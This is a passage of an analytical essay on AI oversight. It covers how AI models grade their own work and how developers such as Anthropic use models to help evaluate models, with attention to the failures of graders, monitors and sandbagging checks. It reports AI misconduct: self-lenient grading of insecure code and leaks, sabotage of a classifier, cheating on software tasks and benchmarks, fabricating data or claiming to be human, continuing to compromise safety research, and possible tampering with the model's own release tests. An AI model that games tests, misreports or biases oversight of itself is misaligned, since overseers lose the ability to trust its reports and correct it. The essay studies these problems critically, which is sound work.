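Carro and colleagues found that advice could make a model less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the right answer 84 per cent of the time alone and 77 per cent of the time after a consultancy. A debate also seemed to lower its accuracy, from 85 to 79 per cent, though that fall was not statistically significant. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent after debates, while a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model that knows a subject well will also judge an adviser well.

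Carro and colleagues set up panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed some copies to begin with a mistaken belief. Discussion did not significantly improve the copies' answers, and it made the panel's answer worse when the copies had to reach a consensus. Copies in the minority tended to switch to the majority's view, and did so more often when they had started with the correct belief. Mixed panels of seven, drawn from several companies' models, did improve with discussion, from 58 to 64 per cent.

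### When a model grades its own work

An overseer with thousands of decisions to review may want a model to judge as well as advise. A model grader is an AI model that scores the outputs or behaviour of an AI model. If the grader is the system being evaluated, an added danger is self-preference, a tendency to score its own outputs above equally good outputs from others.

Counting how often a model ranks its own work first can overstate its self-preference, because its work may be better. Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 problems, which have known solutions. A gets 700 right and B gets 600, and their mistakes are unrelated. A then compares the two answers to each problem and chooses the one it judges better. In 280 cases only A's answer is right, and in 180 only B's is. In the remaining 540, both are right or both are wrong. A perfect grader that split the ties evenly would choose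 A's answer 550 times. If A chose its own answer 650 times, only the extra 100 would need another explanation, such as self-preference.

Even those 100 might not be due to favouritism. If A got a problem wrong because it misread the question, it may misread it again when grading and mark its own wrong answer as right. This would harm the overseer as much as favouritism would.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on why models prefer their own writing. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing and that this ability was linked to self-preference. Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity, since models give higher scores to text they find predictable, which includes their own. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that models also favour the output of related models. Chen and colleagues, who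 used problems with verifiable answers, found that self-preference is most harmful when the grader's own answer is wrong.

Khullar and colleagues removed differences in quality and style by keeping the action the same and changing only how it reached the grader. In some runs, a model rated an action shown earlier in the conversation as its own work. In others, it rated the same action in a new conversation, where the user presented it. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on computer code and on office tasks such as handling email.

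All the models were more lenient in at least some tests when an action appeared to be their own. In one test, they became five times as likely to approve insecure code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Extreme reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

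In one coding test, Khullar and colleagues ran the code to find out whether it worked. In a new conversation, a grader rated a working piece of code higher than a faulty one about 99 times in 100. That fell to 92 times in 100 when the grader rated code it had written in the previous turn, and to 89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply. This leniency raised ratings of faulty code more than ratings of working code, so raising the pass mark would not have restored the lost accuracy.

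The bias can occur without the model deliberately protecting itself. Khullar and colleagues found it in models that were very unlikely to be scheming, and they compare it to the way people defend a choice once they have made it. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably reduce the bias. One fairly easy way to avoid it is to have the grader rate the action in a new conversation. The agency should therefore not use the session that decided an application to evaluate that decision.

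A grader could pass a check before it is used and still be too lenient when it grades its own work. Developers often test graders on stored examples written by other models or people. In the coding test, graders rated other models' code accurately even when the conversation presented it as their own, and their accuracy fell only when they had actually written the code.

### Changing the name on the transcript

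Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a different test. Anthropic uses Claude models to review records of other Claude models' behaviour, and wanted to know whether a grader would score a transcript more leniently if it believed the transcript was Claude's. Anthropic gave several Claude models a set of transcripts, some of which showed an AI agent misbehaving, for example by giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. Each model scored every transcript from 0 to 10 for safe behaviour. The instructions sometimes named Claude as the author and sometimes another company's model.

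Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave higher scores to transcripts with Claude's name on them, especially when the instructions included a reminder that they were Claude. The difference was less than 0.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Both names were false, since the transcripts came from a model that was not among the graders. This kept the quality of the behaviour constant but meant that no grader saw its own work. Anthropic acknowledges that the test does not measure whether a grader can identify its own work without a label.

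In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the test would be invalid if the model could work out the real author, because it would then ignore the label. If Opus 4.6 realised that neither name was correct, it would have no reason to score the two versions differently, even if it favoured its own work. He adds that a model trying to cooperate with copies of itself might sensibly rely on how the text reads instead of its stated author. He does not object to Anthropic running the test but does not consider it decisive.

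Khullar and colleagues' results partly support him. They also named an author in a new conversation, and the average scores usually differed by no more than half a point between named authors. The large shifts appeared when a model rated something it really had just produced. Labels can therefore have a small effect even if a model has a much larger bias towards its own work.

But their results also count against the more worrying version of his objection. When models rated their own code in a new conversation, they separated working code from faulty code almost perfectly. If they recognised the code as their own, this did not make them noticeably lenient in judging whether it worked. Anthropic's test also used new transcripts, so it is closer to this condition than to a model rating what it has just done. We don't yet know whether graders judge misbehaviour, which no test suite can confirm,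 as fairly as they judge faulty code.

An average of 0.2 points can also hide large individual errors. If a grader added 8 points to one transcript in 50 and scored the rest fairly, the average difference would be 0.16 points. An overseer looking for rare, serious failures would need to see the distribution of differences as well as the average.

A fuller test would vary the label and the real author separately. The grader would score its own transcripts and other models' transcripts, each labelled once as its own and once as another model's, and people would score the same transcripts without labels. If the grader scored its own work higher than people did whichever label it carried, it would be favouring something in the text. If only the label made a difference, removing labels would be enough to prevent the bias.

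### Would the judge keep the adviser?

In all these experiments, the judge decides whether an answer or an action is acceptable. No one has to decide whether to keep using the adviser, and a judge loses nothing by rejecting its advice. The experiments are therefore good evidence that judges adopt an adviser's errors, but they provide almost no evidence about the dependence channel. They also don't test the disclosure channel, because a consultant with an assigned answer gains nothing from a more lenient judge.

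To study dependence, researchers would need people who use an AI adviser, come to value it and then have to judge it. Participants could start with half an hour of paid work, such as checking invoices, with an AI system to help them. They would then read a file about an AI system's record on a different job and decide whether to withdraw it from use. Keeping a faulty system would cost a group of strangers £30, and withdrawing any system, faulty or not, would cost them £1.50. Afterwards the participants would check more invoices, and having an adviser for this work would be worth about £3 to them.

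The researchers would write the file themselves and give every participant the same one. The adviser would not have handled any of the evidence and would have nothing to disclose, so the other two channels could not affect participants' decisions. Before deciding, participants would estimate the chance that the system was faulty and earn a bonus for accuracy. Researchers could then distinguish people who were lenient from people who had read the file more optimistically.

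The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of three conditions:

- **Loss:** the file concerns the participant's own adviser, and anyone who withdraws it must do the remaining invoices alone.
- **Replacement:** the file concerns the participant's own adviser, but anyone who withdraws it gets an equally good one.
- **Stranger:** the file concerns a system that the participant has never used, and withdrawing it leaves their own adviser in place.

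If people withdrew the system less often in the loss condition than in the replacement condition, the difference would measure dependence. If they were also more lenient in the replacement condition than in the stranger condition, that would suggest familiarity or gratitude, since they would not be losing any help.

Some leniency in the loss condition would be reasonable. The sums are in the same proportions as in the earlier housing example, so someone who cared equally about their own money and the strangers' should withdraw the system above a 5 per cent risk if it is replaceable and above 15 per cent if it is not. A file suggesting a 10 per cent risk would test whether people count the loss of the adviser at all, and one suggesting 25 per cent would test whether they protect it even when the £3 can't justify doing so. The fault would have to be unrelated to the quality of the advice, or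 people might withdraw the system just because they expected it to handle invoices badly.

Such an experiment would be affordable. If 70 per cent of people withdrew the system in the replacement condition and 55 per cent in the loss condition, researchers would need about 160 people per condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. All three conditions would need about 480 people for each version of the file, slightly fewer than Carro and colleagues recruited.

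The harder problem is that half an hour and £3 poorly reproduce the dependence of an office that has worked with one system for four years and partly forgotten how to manage without it. A null result might mean only that the participants had not become dependent. A government with many local housing agencies could run a more realistic version by promising a random half of them an equally good assistant whatever they decided about the current system. If those agencies then restricted the current system more often than the rest, the difference would estimate how much the fear of losing it had been affecting reviews.

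## What AI developers report about models that help evaluate themselves

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it disclosed that staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that ran its own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. In the system card, the report a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and safety, Anthropic wrote that "the evaluation process itself increasingly relies on our models". It warned that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure its capabilities, and that teams working to tight deadlines may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

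Suppose a grading program rejects correct answers because of how the model formats them. The model suggests a fix, the scores change, and an engineer with a deadline has to decide whether the new scores are right. A hostile model could use the fix to hide an ability, but an honest model could also cause the same error by misunderstanding what the test is meant to measure. The engineer might miss the error in either case.

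Relying on the model also makes it more disruptive to distrust it. If the engineers had concluded that Opus 4.6 was untrustworthy, they would have had to check or redo everything it had fixed. Like the head of the housing agency, they stood to lose an assistant, but they would also have lost some of their tests. Their incentive to keep trusting the model is an inference, and Anthropic's account gives no evidence that it swayed anyone.

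### Why Anthropic thought the risk small

Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking the practice posed no significant risk. It believed models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, meaning harmful aims that a model pursues consistently, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

The second reason depends partly on the evidence that is in doubt. Anthropic would also have found nothing if the model had successfully tampered with the tests. The disclosure mentions tests of capability, so the tests of the model's goals may have been unaffected, but Anthropic did not list the tests the model had worked on.

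The first reason avoids this circularity because Anthropic could have held it before testing Opus 4.6, so the conclusion has to depend mostly on it. But confidence in the training methods also comes partly from assessments of earlier models, and those assessments can have the same weakness.

Neither reason deals with honest mistakes by the model. Anthropic did have some evidence on deliberate sabotage of code. It asked several models to write a classifier, a program that flags certain content, in a scenario where each flag would cost the company money. Opus 4.6 never sabotaged the classifier, while the older Opus 4.1 did so 0.8 per cent of the time. Anthropic also re-ran 9,000 past coding requests from its own staff with Opus 4.6 and found no sabotage. It conceded that the classifier scenario was contrived, so a model that recognised it as a test might have behaved better than usual.

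### What the release decision rested on

Tampering with the capability tests would have done less damage than the disclosure might suggest, because Anthropic did not mainly rely on them. It had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, which would have triggered further safety obligations. The model had already passed most of the automated tests designed to rule this out. In one, it made a program run 427 times faster, when Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold improvement would take a human expert 40 hours. These scores suggested that the model might have this capability, so Anthropic could not use them to rule it out and relied mainly on a survey of its staff instead.

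For biological weapons, Anthropic cited a trial in which experts with PhDs used the model to write instructions for reconstructing a virus. Their instructions contained 6.6 critical failures on average, and Anthropic would have treated fewer than 1.8 as a warning sign. The experts had one day less than those who tested the previous model, which may partly explain why they did worse. But people did the work in this trial, so faulty test software would probably have made little difference.

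The alignment assessment, which examines whether a model behaves as its makers intend, relied more on AI models. Much of it consisted of automated investigations, and Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 to score the records. Models therefore produced much of the evidence for the finding that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals, whereas the most important capability findings came from people. Anthropic used the finding about goals to justify its lack of concern about the debugging.

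### Checks inside the company

Several teams at Anthropic tested the model for specific dangerous abilities and wrote a report, which a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, received both the report and the criticism and made the decision. A separate team can notice weak arguments and missing tests, but it is less likely to notice a faulty score if it starts from the report, just as the housing agency's retired judges could not see what the file left out.

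Anthropic also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to avoid restrictions. It randomly sampled 1,000 records from tests of dangerous capabilities in several versions of Opus 4.6. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each record for refusals, deliberate errors, unhelpfulness and anything else that looked worrying. Researchers then reviewed the grader's responses on the flagged records and found no explicit sandbagging.

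If the grader detected every case, finding none in 1,000 would mean the true rate was unlikely to be above 0.3 per cent. If it detected only half, the limit would be 0.6 per cent. Those rates are low, but a model would need to underperform only on the few tests that decide which safeguards apply. Researchers followed up only the records the grader flagged, so they could not discover what it had missed. Sonnet 4.5 was one of the models that scored transcripts more leniently when they carried Claude's name, though Anthropic did not report whether this affected its grading here.

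Anthropic's second check compared scores across versions of the model, so it did not depend on a grader's reading of the records. If a model learns to hide an ability during training, later versions should do worse than earlier ones on some tests. Performance clearly dropped on eight of about 200 tasks, and Anthropic could explain six of the drops. In three, for example, later versions refused to help with weapons-related questions, while a version without safety training scored highly. The other two drops, also on weapons-related tasks, remained unexplained, although a brief investigation suggested harmless variation. Anthropic acknowledged that checks like these could easily miss subtle sandbagging if the model never wrote down its intention.

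Using Claude to inspect evaluations also had benefits. Anthropic tried a new method in which Claude compared results across all the autonomy tests. Claude identified faults in the test software and found that Opus 4.6 had used forbidden solutions in part of one test. Staff had previously caught such violations by reading records themselves. A Claude model produced evidence against a Claude model, which is some reason to think its help is useful. Anthropic planned to use Claude more widely to monitor its evaluations.

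### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic settled the research question by asking 16 people whether, given three months of better tools, Opus 4.6 could probably replace an entry-level researcher in their area. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it was already possible.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more alarming answers. Some of their other answers had seemed inconsistent, since a few doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. All five either had been thinking of an easier or different standard or became more pessimistic about the model when they reconsidered. The final count was zero out of 16.

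The follow-up may have corrected misunderstandings, but it could change the result in only one direction. Anthropic does not report asking whether any of the other 11 had applied too strict a standard. A fairer procedure would have clarified the question with everyone, preferably through someone who did not know their original answers.

The survey has one advantage over the automated tests in that its respondents judged the model from their own work rather than from scores the model had helped produce. Anthropic also deliberately included people who were not heavy users, which should reduce any bias from attachment to the tool. Anthropic had already decided to write the main safety document that a positive finding would have required, so less depended on the survey's result than might appear.

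### METR's outside review

That document was a report on the risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the model that could contribute to a later catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed it in March. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though METR was less satisfied with Anthropic's reasoning.

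METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the alignment assessment. Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment, but METR was uncertain. METR thought the model could probably recognise many of the artificial scenarios, which would make good behaviour in them less informative. METR also knew of misconduct that the assessment had missed. For instance, Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10 per cent of METR's runs on one set of long software tasks.

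METR accepted Anthropic's view that its training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous goals. But it thought training and scale might have changed too much since Opus 4.5 for that model's good behaviour to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. This matters for the February disclosure because the training methods were the part of Anthropic's defence that did not depend on testing Opus 4.6.

The staff survey did not persuade METR either. METR doubted that such a small survey would reliably catch emerging capabilities, and suspected that the follow-up might have pressured people to change their answers. METR was more confident overall partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not come from Anthropic's tests, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

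Much of METR's evidence came from Anthropic. METR read the unredacted report and a draft by the internal stress-testing team, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. Some answers removed concerns and others raised new ones. For example, Anthropic told METR that its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about sabotage but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments.

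To get this access, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and accepted that Anthropic could veto publication. METR says it made one minor criticism less revealing and omitted nothing important to its main conclusions. It wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto. The arrangement resembles the disclosure channel, except that a company discloses the information and gets control over publication in return. The published review shows little sign of leniency, but readers would never have seen a review that Anthropic vetoed.

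The review does not discuss Anthropic's use of Opus 4.6 to debug its own tests, but it does address Anthropic's related use of AI to scan training tasks for incentives to seek power. For important reviews of this kind, METR recommended using several different language models, with people checking their judgements, so that models could not easily collude and one model's blind spot would matter less. Opus 4.6 had done the debugging through Claude Code. Anthropic monitored 10 per cent of its internal use of that tool at the time, and METR wanted it to monitor nearly all.

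### What the critics wanted

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought Anthropic's reasons for ruling out the higher danger level were flimsy and objected to Claude models doing so much of the evaluation. Mowshowitz quotes him calling for independent evaluators "with real authority".

Mowshowitz put more emphasis on how little time there was for testing. He wrote that new models were arriving every month or two and that outside testers had only days with each. He thought he would probably have been comfortable with the release of Opus 4.6 if Anthropic had tested it properly.

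Both men and METR disagree with Anthropic mostly about how much assurance a developer should have before it releases a model. Their criticisms are not evidence that Opus 4.6 was dangerous. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* credits Anthropic with more transparency than any other leading developer, but makes the narrower complaint that it acknowledged the circularity without resolving it. That seems right to me, because Anthropic gave reasons to think the model was harmless but no reason to think its tests would have revealed a harmful model that had helped to repair them.

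Wildeford's remedy would need Mowshowitz's as well. Independent evaluators with the authority to stop a release would still need time to find a reason to stop it. If they had three days to examine a model, they would be under the same pressure as the housing agency's staff to ask it for help.

### A newer model checks the report

In April, before publishing the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it had decided not to release generally, to review the section on alignment. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026) quotes the request and much of the answer. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft and access to relevant internal discussions, and asked it to compare the two and identify material misrepresentations or missing concerns.

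Mythos Preview judged the draft a fair summary, but wrote that some of the opening points were milder than the detailed sections or the language researchers had used while working. It added that the authors had written under time pressure, had wanted more time to resolve some questions, and had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. It advised readers to weigh the conclusions accordingly. Anthropic published these remarks in full.

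The most important caveat was that Opus 4.7 became more deceptive when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. The increase was modest but slightly larger than in earlier models. In some cases the model fabricated data or claimed to be human. Anthropic found this moderately concerning because some of the model's apparent honesty might depend on conditions that resemble a test.

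Mowshowitz points out in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Anthropic asked whether the draft matched its internal investigations, not whether those investigations were right about Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview's review can therefore detect whether the company softened its findings for the public, but not an error that everyone in the company shares, because Mythos Preview learned about Opus 4.7 from the same people.

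The idea has promise within those limits. Drake Thomas of Anthropic argued that outsiders can more easily trust a company not to lie about a model's answer than trust the company's own judgement on a question in which it has a stake. A model can also read internal discussions that a company will not show to rivals or the public, without taking the secrets in them outside the company.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wanted to know what Mythos Preview would do with summaries that were unreasonable to various degrees. Anthropic could test this by planting small errors in some copies of the draft and serious errors in others, then having the model review each copy separately. If it also called the seriously distorted copies fair, its approval of the real draft would be very weak evidence that the draft was fair.

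There is also some doubt about Mythos Preview as a reviewer. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* describes it as the company's best-aligned model. But *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card* reports that when researchers started the model partway through a task in which it had already begun to compromise safety research, it continued to do so more often than earlier models had. Its written reasoning also became a less faithful guide to what it was doing. This is a concern for a model that reviews safety research, though the test does not show that Mythos Preview would bias a review.

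### Whether the promised mitigations arrived

In February, Anthropic said that it was monitoring the risk of models influencing their own evaluations, and that it was developing mitigations. It did not say what the mitigations would be, so it is difficult to establish whether it introduced them. Some later changes are relevant, although Anthropic did not present them as those mitigations.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic published in May, again includes a review by a Claude model, in a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". This review guards against misleading reports, whereas the February disclosure concerned faulty tests. Unlike the February card, the May card has no separate section on evaluation integrity under time pressure, so it is unclear whether engineers had stopped having models debug their own tests or had come to regard it as routine.

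Opus 4.8 was also much less likely than any earlier Claude model to leave flaws in code unreported. This would help in debugging, because an engineer needs the assistant to report when a fix might have broken something. But Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, which makes it a less comfortable choice for repairing grading software. The effects on its behaviour appeared modest, and Anthropic considered the trend worth watching.

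METR had suggested testing Anthropic's review processes, including its scans of training tasks, by deliberately trying to defeat them. A month later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview included a section on such attempts against its monitoring of training. These attempts address the problem more directly than another review of the text would, although they concern training and not release tests.

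Anthropic still seems to rely heavily on its own models as evaluators. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* objects that the evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. It argues that some of the verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. METR's advice to use several different models would partly address this objection.

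Anthropic's overall assessment did become less favourable later in the year. In July, the card for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties and referred to very low alignment risk from Claude Fable 5, the most capable model on general release. By the time of the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, not to a model reviewing another's assessment and finding it too generous.

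### Has a model corrupted its own release tests?

There appears to be no public case of a model using its role as an assistant to corrupt the evaluation that decided its own release. But there are documented cases of models getting undeserved scores, and of faulty tests misleading the people who ran them.

Opus 4.6 produced several cases of the first kind. After publishing the model's scores, Anthropic improved its method of detecting cheating and found cases it had missed. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, it found three more questions that the model had solved in unintended ways, and lowered the best single-agent score from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent. A version with several agents had 11 such solutions. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and ran those 11 questions again, eight of the answers were still correct. The corrections were tiny, and the model had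 exploited the questions without altering the software that marked them. But the model's own conduct had made the first published scores slightly too high, and nobody noticed until after the release.

The faulty tests of covert sabotage were a larger error and made Opus 4.6 look worse than it was. In these tests, researchers tell a model to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Anthropic originally reported that Opus 4.6 succeeded 18 per cent of the time when the monitor could see its reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, the Opus 4.7 card gives no more than 1.5 per cent for the same model. The later tests may have differed in other ways, but Anthropic had by then told METR about problems with the earlier ones. Nobody has suggested that Opus 4.6 caused those problems. They show that a safety measurement can be badly wrong without any interference, which would make deliberate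 interference hard to detect.

Other developers' practices are harder to assess. OpenAI has described how its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped with its own development. If that help included repairing tests or interpreting their results, it carries the risk that Anthropic described. Anthropic has also used its own models to rate how far AI has automated its research, for an index published in September 2026. A model that overrates its contribution would make automation look more advanced than it is, while one that underrates it would falsely reassure people that automation is less advanced. People could check for either error by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's scores.

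All of these accounts are self-reports by developers. Anthropic appears so often because it publishes hundreds of pages about each model, while critics could not have quoted a company that published nothing about how it debugged its tests. The lack of a known case of corruption is therefore only mildly reassuring. Developers may not have looked for one, and those who used the evaluated model to help them look could have missed it.

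## Ways to separate advice from evaluation

METR advises using several different language models for important reviews and having people check the models' judgements, which is one way to keep an AI system from grading itself. Other ways range from opening a new conversation to hiring an outside auditor. Stronger separation makes an evaluator less dependent on the system, but it can cut the evaluator off from information the system has. Adams and Ferreira's dual-board theorem implies that separating advice from evaluation is worthwhile only if the evaluator can get the facts on its own.

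### A fresh copy or a sibling model

The smallest step is for the agency to ask a new session of the same model whether an application was decided well, instead of asking the session that decided it. This takes almost no effort and avoids the extra leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when graders rated work they had just produced.

Using a new copy does little else. If the model misunderstands a rule about shared tenancies, the new copy will probably misunderstand it too and approve the mistaken refusals. The dependence channel stays open because the agency would still lose its adviser if it ended the system's authority. The disclosure channel also stays open because the new copy has no more insight into the refusals in March than the staff do.

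A different model from the same developer might understand the rule, but it may still judge a related model a little too favourably. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found this bias in four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Judges from each family compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, and no judge saw its own work. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62 per cent of the available support. Judges from the other families gave them 54 per cent because the answers were good, so the gap of about 8 points is a better measure of bias than the full 62 per cent. By that measure, all four families favoured their own, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points.

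Familiarity may explain much of this bias. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated bias by 61 per cent. Awuni and colleagues also found a larger problem, unrelated to family. When they swapped the order of the two answers, the judges changed their verdict 55 per cent of the time. An agency that uses any model as a judge should therefore run each comparison in both orders.

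Newer models show the same tendency. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were slightly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family, after adjustment for each judge's strictness and each model's quality.

A checker from the same model family can still help. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model checks another's judgement on questions that contain a misleading cue, such as an appeal to authority. Checking within the Qwen family raised accuracy on the authority questions from 66.5 to 74 per cent. A chain of models from different families did better on three of the four kinds of cue. The best outside checker varied with the cue, so the agency can't just pick the model with the best reputation for resisting bias.

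Using a sibling model may also make the agency less dependent on the model it evaluates. If only the housing model is faulty, the agency could withdraw it and keep the sibling for office work. But the same supplier would sell both models, and it has an interest in renewal.

### Is another developer's model independent?

Buying the second opinion from a rival company removes the supplier's interest in the verdict. It also gives the agency a replacement adviser, which in the earlier example lowered the threshold for withdrawal from 15 to 7 per cent. Its effect on the belief channel, though, depends on whether the two models make different mistakes.

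Different models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 models answering multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

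A model that shares another's mistakes will mark them as correct, even if it doesn't favour that model. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same company. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), a large Qwen model grading without an answer key passed 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, which had a key, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. Across nine judges, Goel and colleagues found that models more similar to the judge received higher marks, even after adjustment for accuracy.

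The models in those studies are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. Each model had to say which of two responses was better, and they were right about 92 per cent of the time. The correlation between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, averaged 0.56. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

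n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With n = 3 and ρ = 0.56, that comes to 1.4, so an overseer who consulted all three companies' models would get less independent evidence than from two unrelated judges. Across a wider set of leading models, pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. A leading model and a small open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07.

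These figures allow a rough comparison of which second reader would help the agency more. Suppose a leading model makes 1,000 yes-or-no judgements and gets 80 wrong. A second leading model, equally accurate and with errors that correlate with the first model's at 0.56, would repeat 48 of those mistakes. It would disagree with the first model on the other 32 mistakes and on 32 correct judgements, so staff who investigated every disagreement would open 64 files and find 32 mistakes. With a small model that is right 66 per cent of the time and has an error correlation of 0.07, staff would find 44 mistakes but would have to open 348 files. Staff who checked only disagreements would still miss 48 mistakes with the second leading model and 36 with the small one, because both models would give the same wrong answer.

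The models may be less alike than they appear, because when the answer key is wrong, models that are all correct seem to make the same mistake. This matters a lot when models are right 92 per cent of the time. If 4 per cent of the key were wrong, such models would show a correlation of about 0.43 even if their real errors were unrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random errors to the key barely changed their result, but they report this for the weaker open-weight judges, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

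*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also leaves the cause open. It found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge, and the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident mistakes. Shared training could explain this, but so could unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters. In practice, the agency should have people carefully decide a few hundred cases and count how many its two models both get wrong.

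### When rivals tested each other

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic also ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison.

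A version of Claude Opus 4 trained to be helpful without the usual safety limits invented the situations and played the users, and Claude Opus 4 scored the conversations. Anthropic's staff also read some of them. OpenAI's models therefore had an evaluator from another developer, but Claude models were still scored by Claude.

The grader did not see which model it was scoring, except in rare cases when a model named itself. Hiding the name guards against favouring a model because of its label, but the grader could still favour prose that is familiar to it. The results are evidence against gross favouritism, since Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, particularly by helping simulated users with harmful requests.

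In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 investigated each model without being given scenarios and scored the results itself. This time o3 did no better than the Claude models. The experiments differed in too many ways to attribute the different result to the grader, but people and a non-Claude model could rescore the same conversations to check whether the grader mattered.

Testing a rival's model also brought practical problems. Anthropic had built its text-based test software for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6 per cent of conversations, which Anthropic blamed on its own set-up. Anthropic also had no access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models and had designed some scenarios around Claude's known faults. For these reasons, Bowman and colleagues avoided precise comparisons of the companies' models.

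No release depended on the exercise because all the models were already public, and neither company could make the other withdraw a model. Each company relaxed some safety filters for the other's tests, and they exchanged results before publishing to avoid misunderstandings. Anthropic expected such joint exercises to remain a small part of its testing because they take so much organising, and thought that publishing tests for anyone to run would often work better.

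### Deciding the tests before asking

The agency can also limit the system's influence by setting its tests and pass marks before consulting the system. For example, it might decide to re-examine a random sample of decisions, treat an error rate above 3 per cent as a failure, and require an explanation for any district with twice the average error rate. It then lodges the plan with the ministry. The system can still help with the calculations, but it can no longer choose the tests or pass marks.

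Fixing the test plan in advance helps with dependence because a reluctant overseer usually has some choice about which results to stress. A faulty system with an 80 per cent chance of failing each of ten unrelated tests has an 89 per cent chance of passing at least one, so an overseer who chooses which test to stress afterwards can usually find a reassuring result. A fixed plan also limits the disclosure channel, since the agency can't quietly lower the pass mark in return for fuller disclosure.

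Researchers can apply the same method to their own work. Hossain and colleagues wrote down beforehand that they expected judges from one model family to share more errors than judges from different families. On their main dataset, the small open-weight judges showed the opposite pattern, and it was clear that the prediction had failed because it was already in writing. Anthropic could also have avoided the one-sided follow-up in its staff survey by setting a rule in advance for querying odd answers.

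The plan will miss faults that nobody thought of in January. The agency should be free to add tests later, as long as a good result on a new test can't cancel a failure on an old one. Missing the pass mark also needs to have consequences. If the head of the agency can renew the system's authority after a failure just by expressing regret in writing, she will be under the same pressure as before. It would be better if that authority lapsed automatically unless the system passed.

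### A team that may not use the system

A stronger arrangement bars evaluators from using the system at all. The agency's programme staff still consult it, but a separate team evaluates it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single decisions, systemic oversight of overall performance, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. Under this ban, clerks who correct individual decisions could keep using the system, but the people who enforce the terms of its authority could not.

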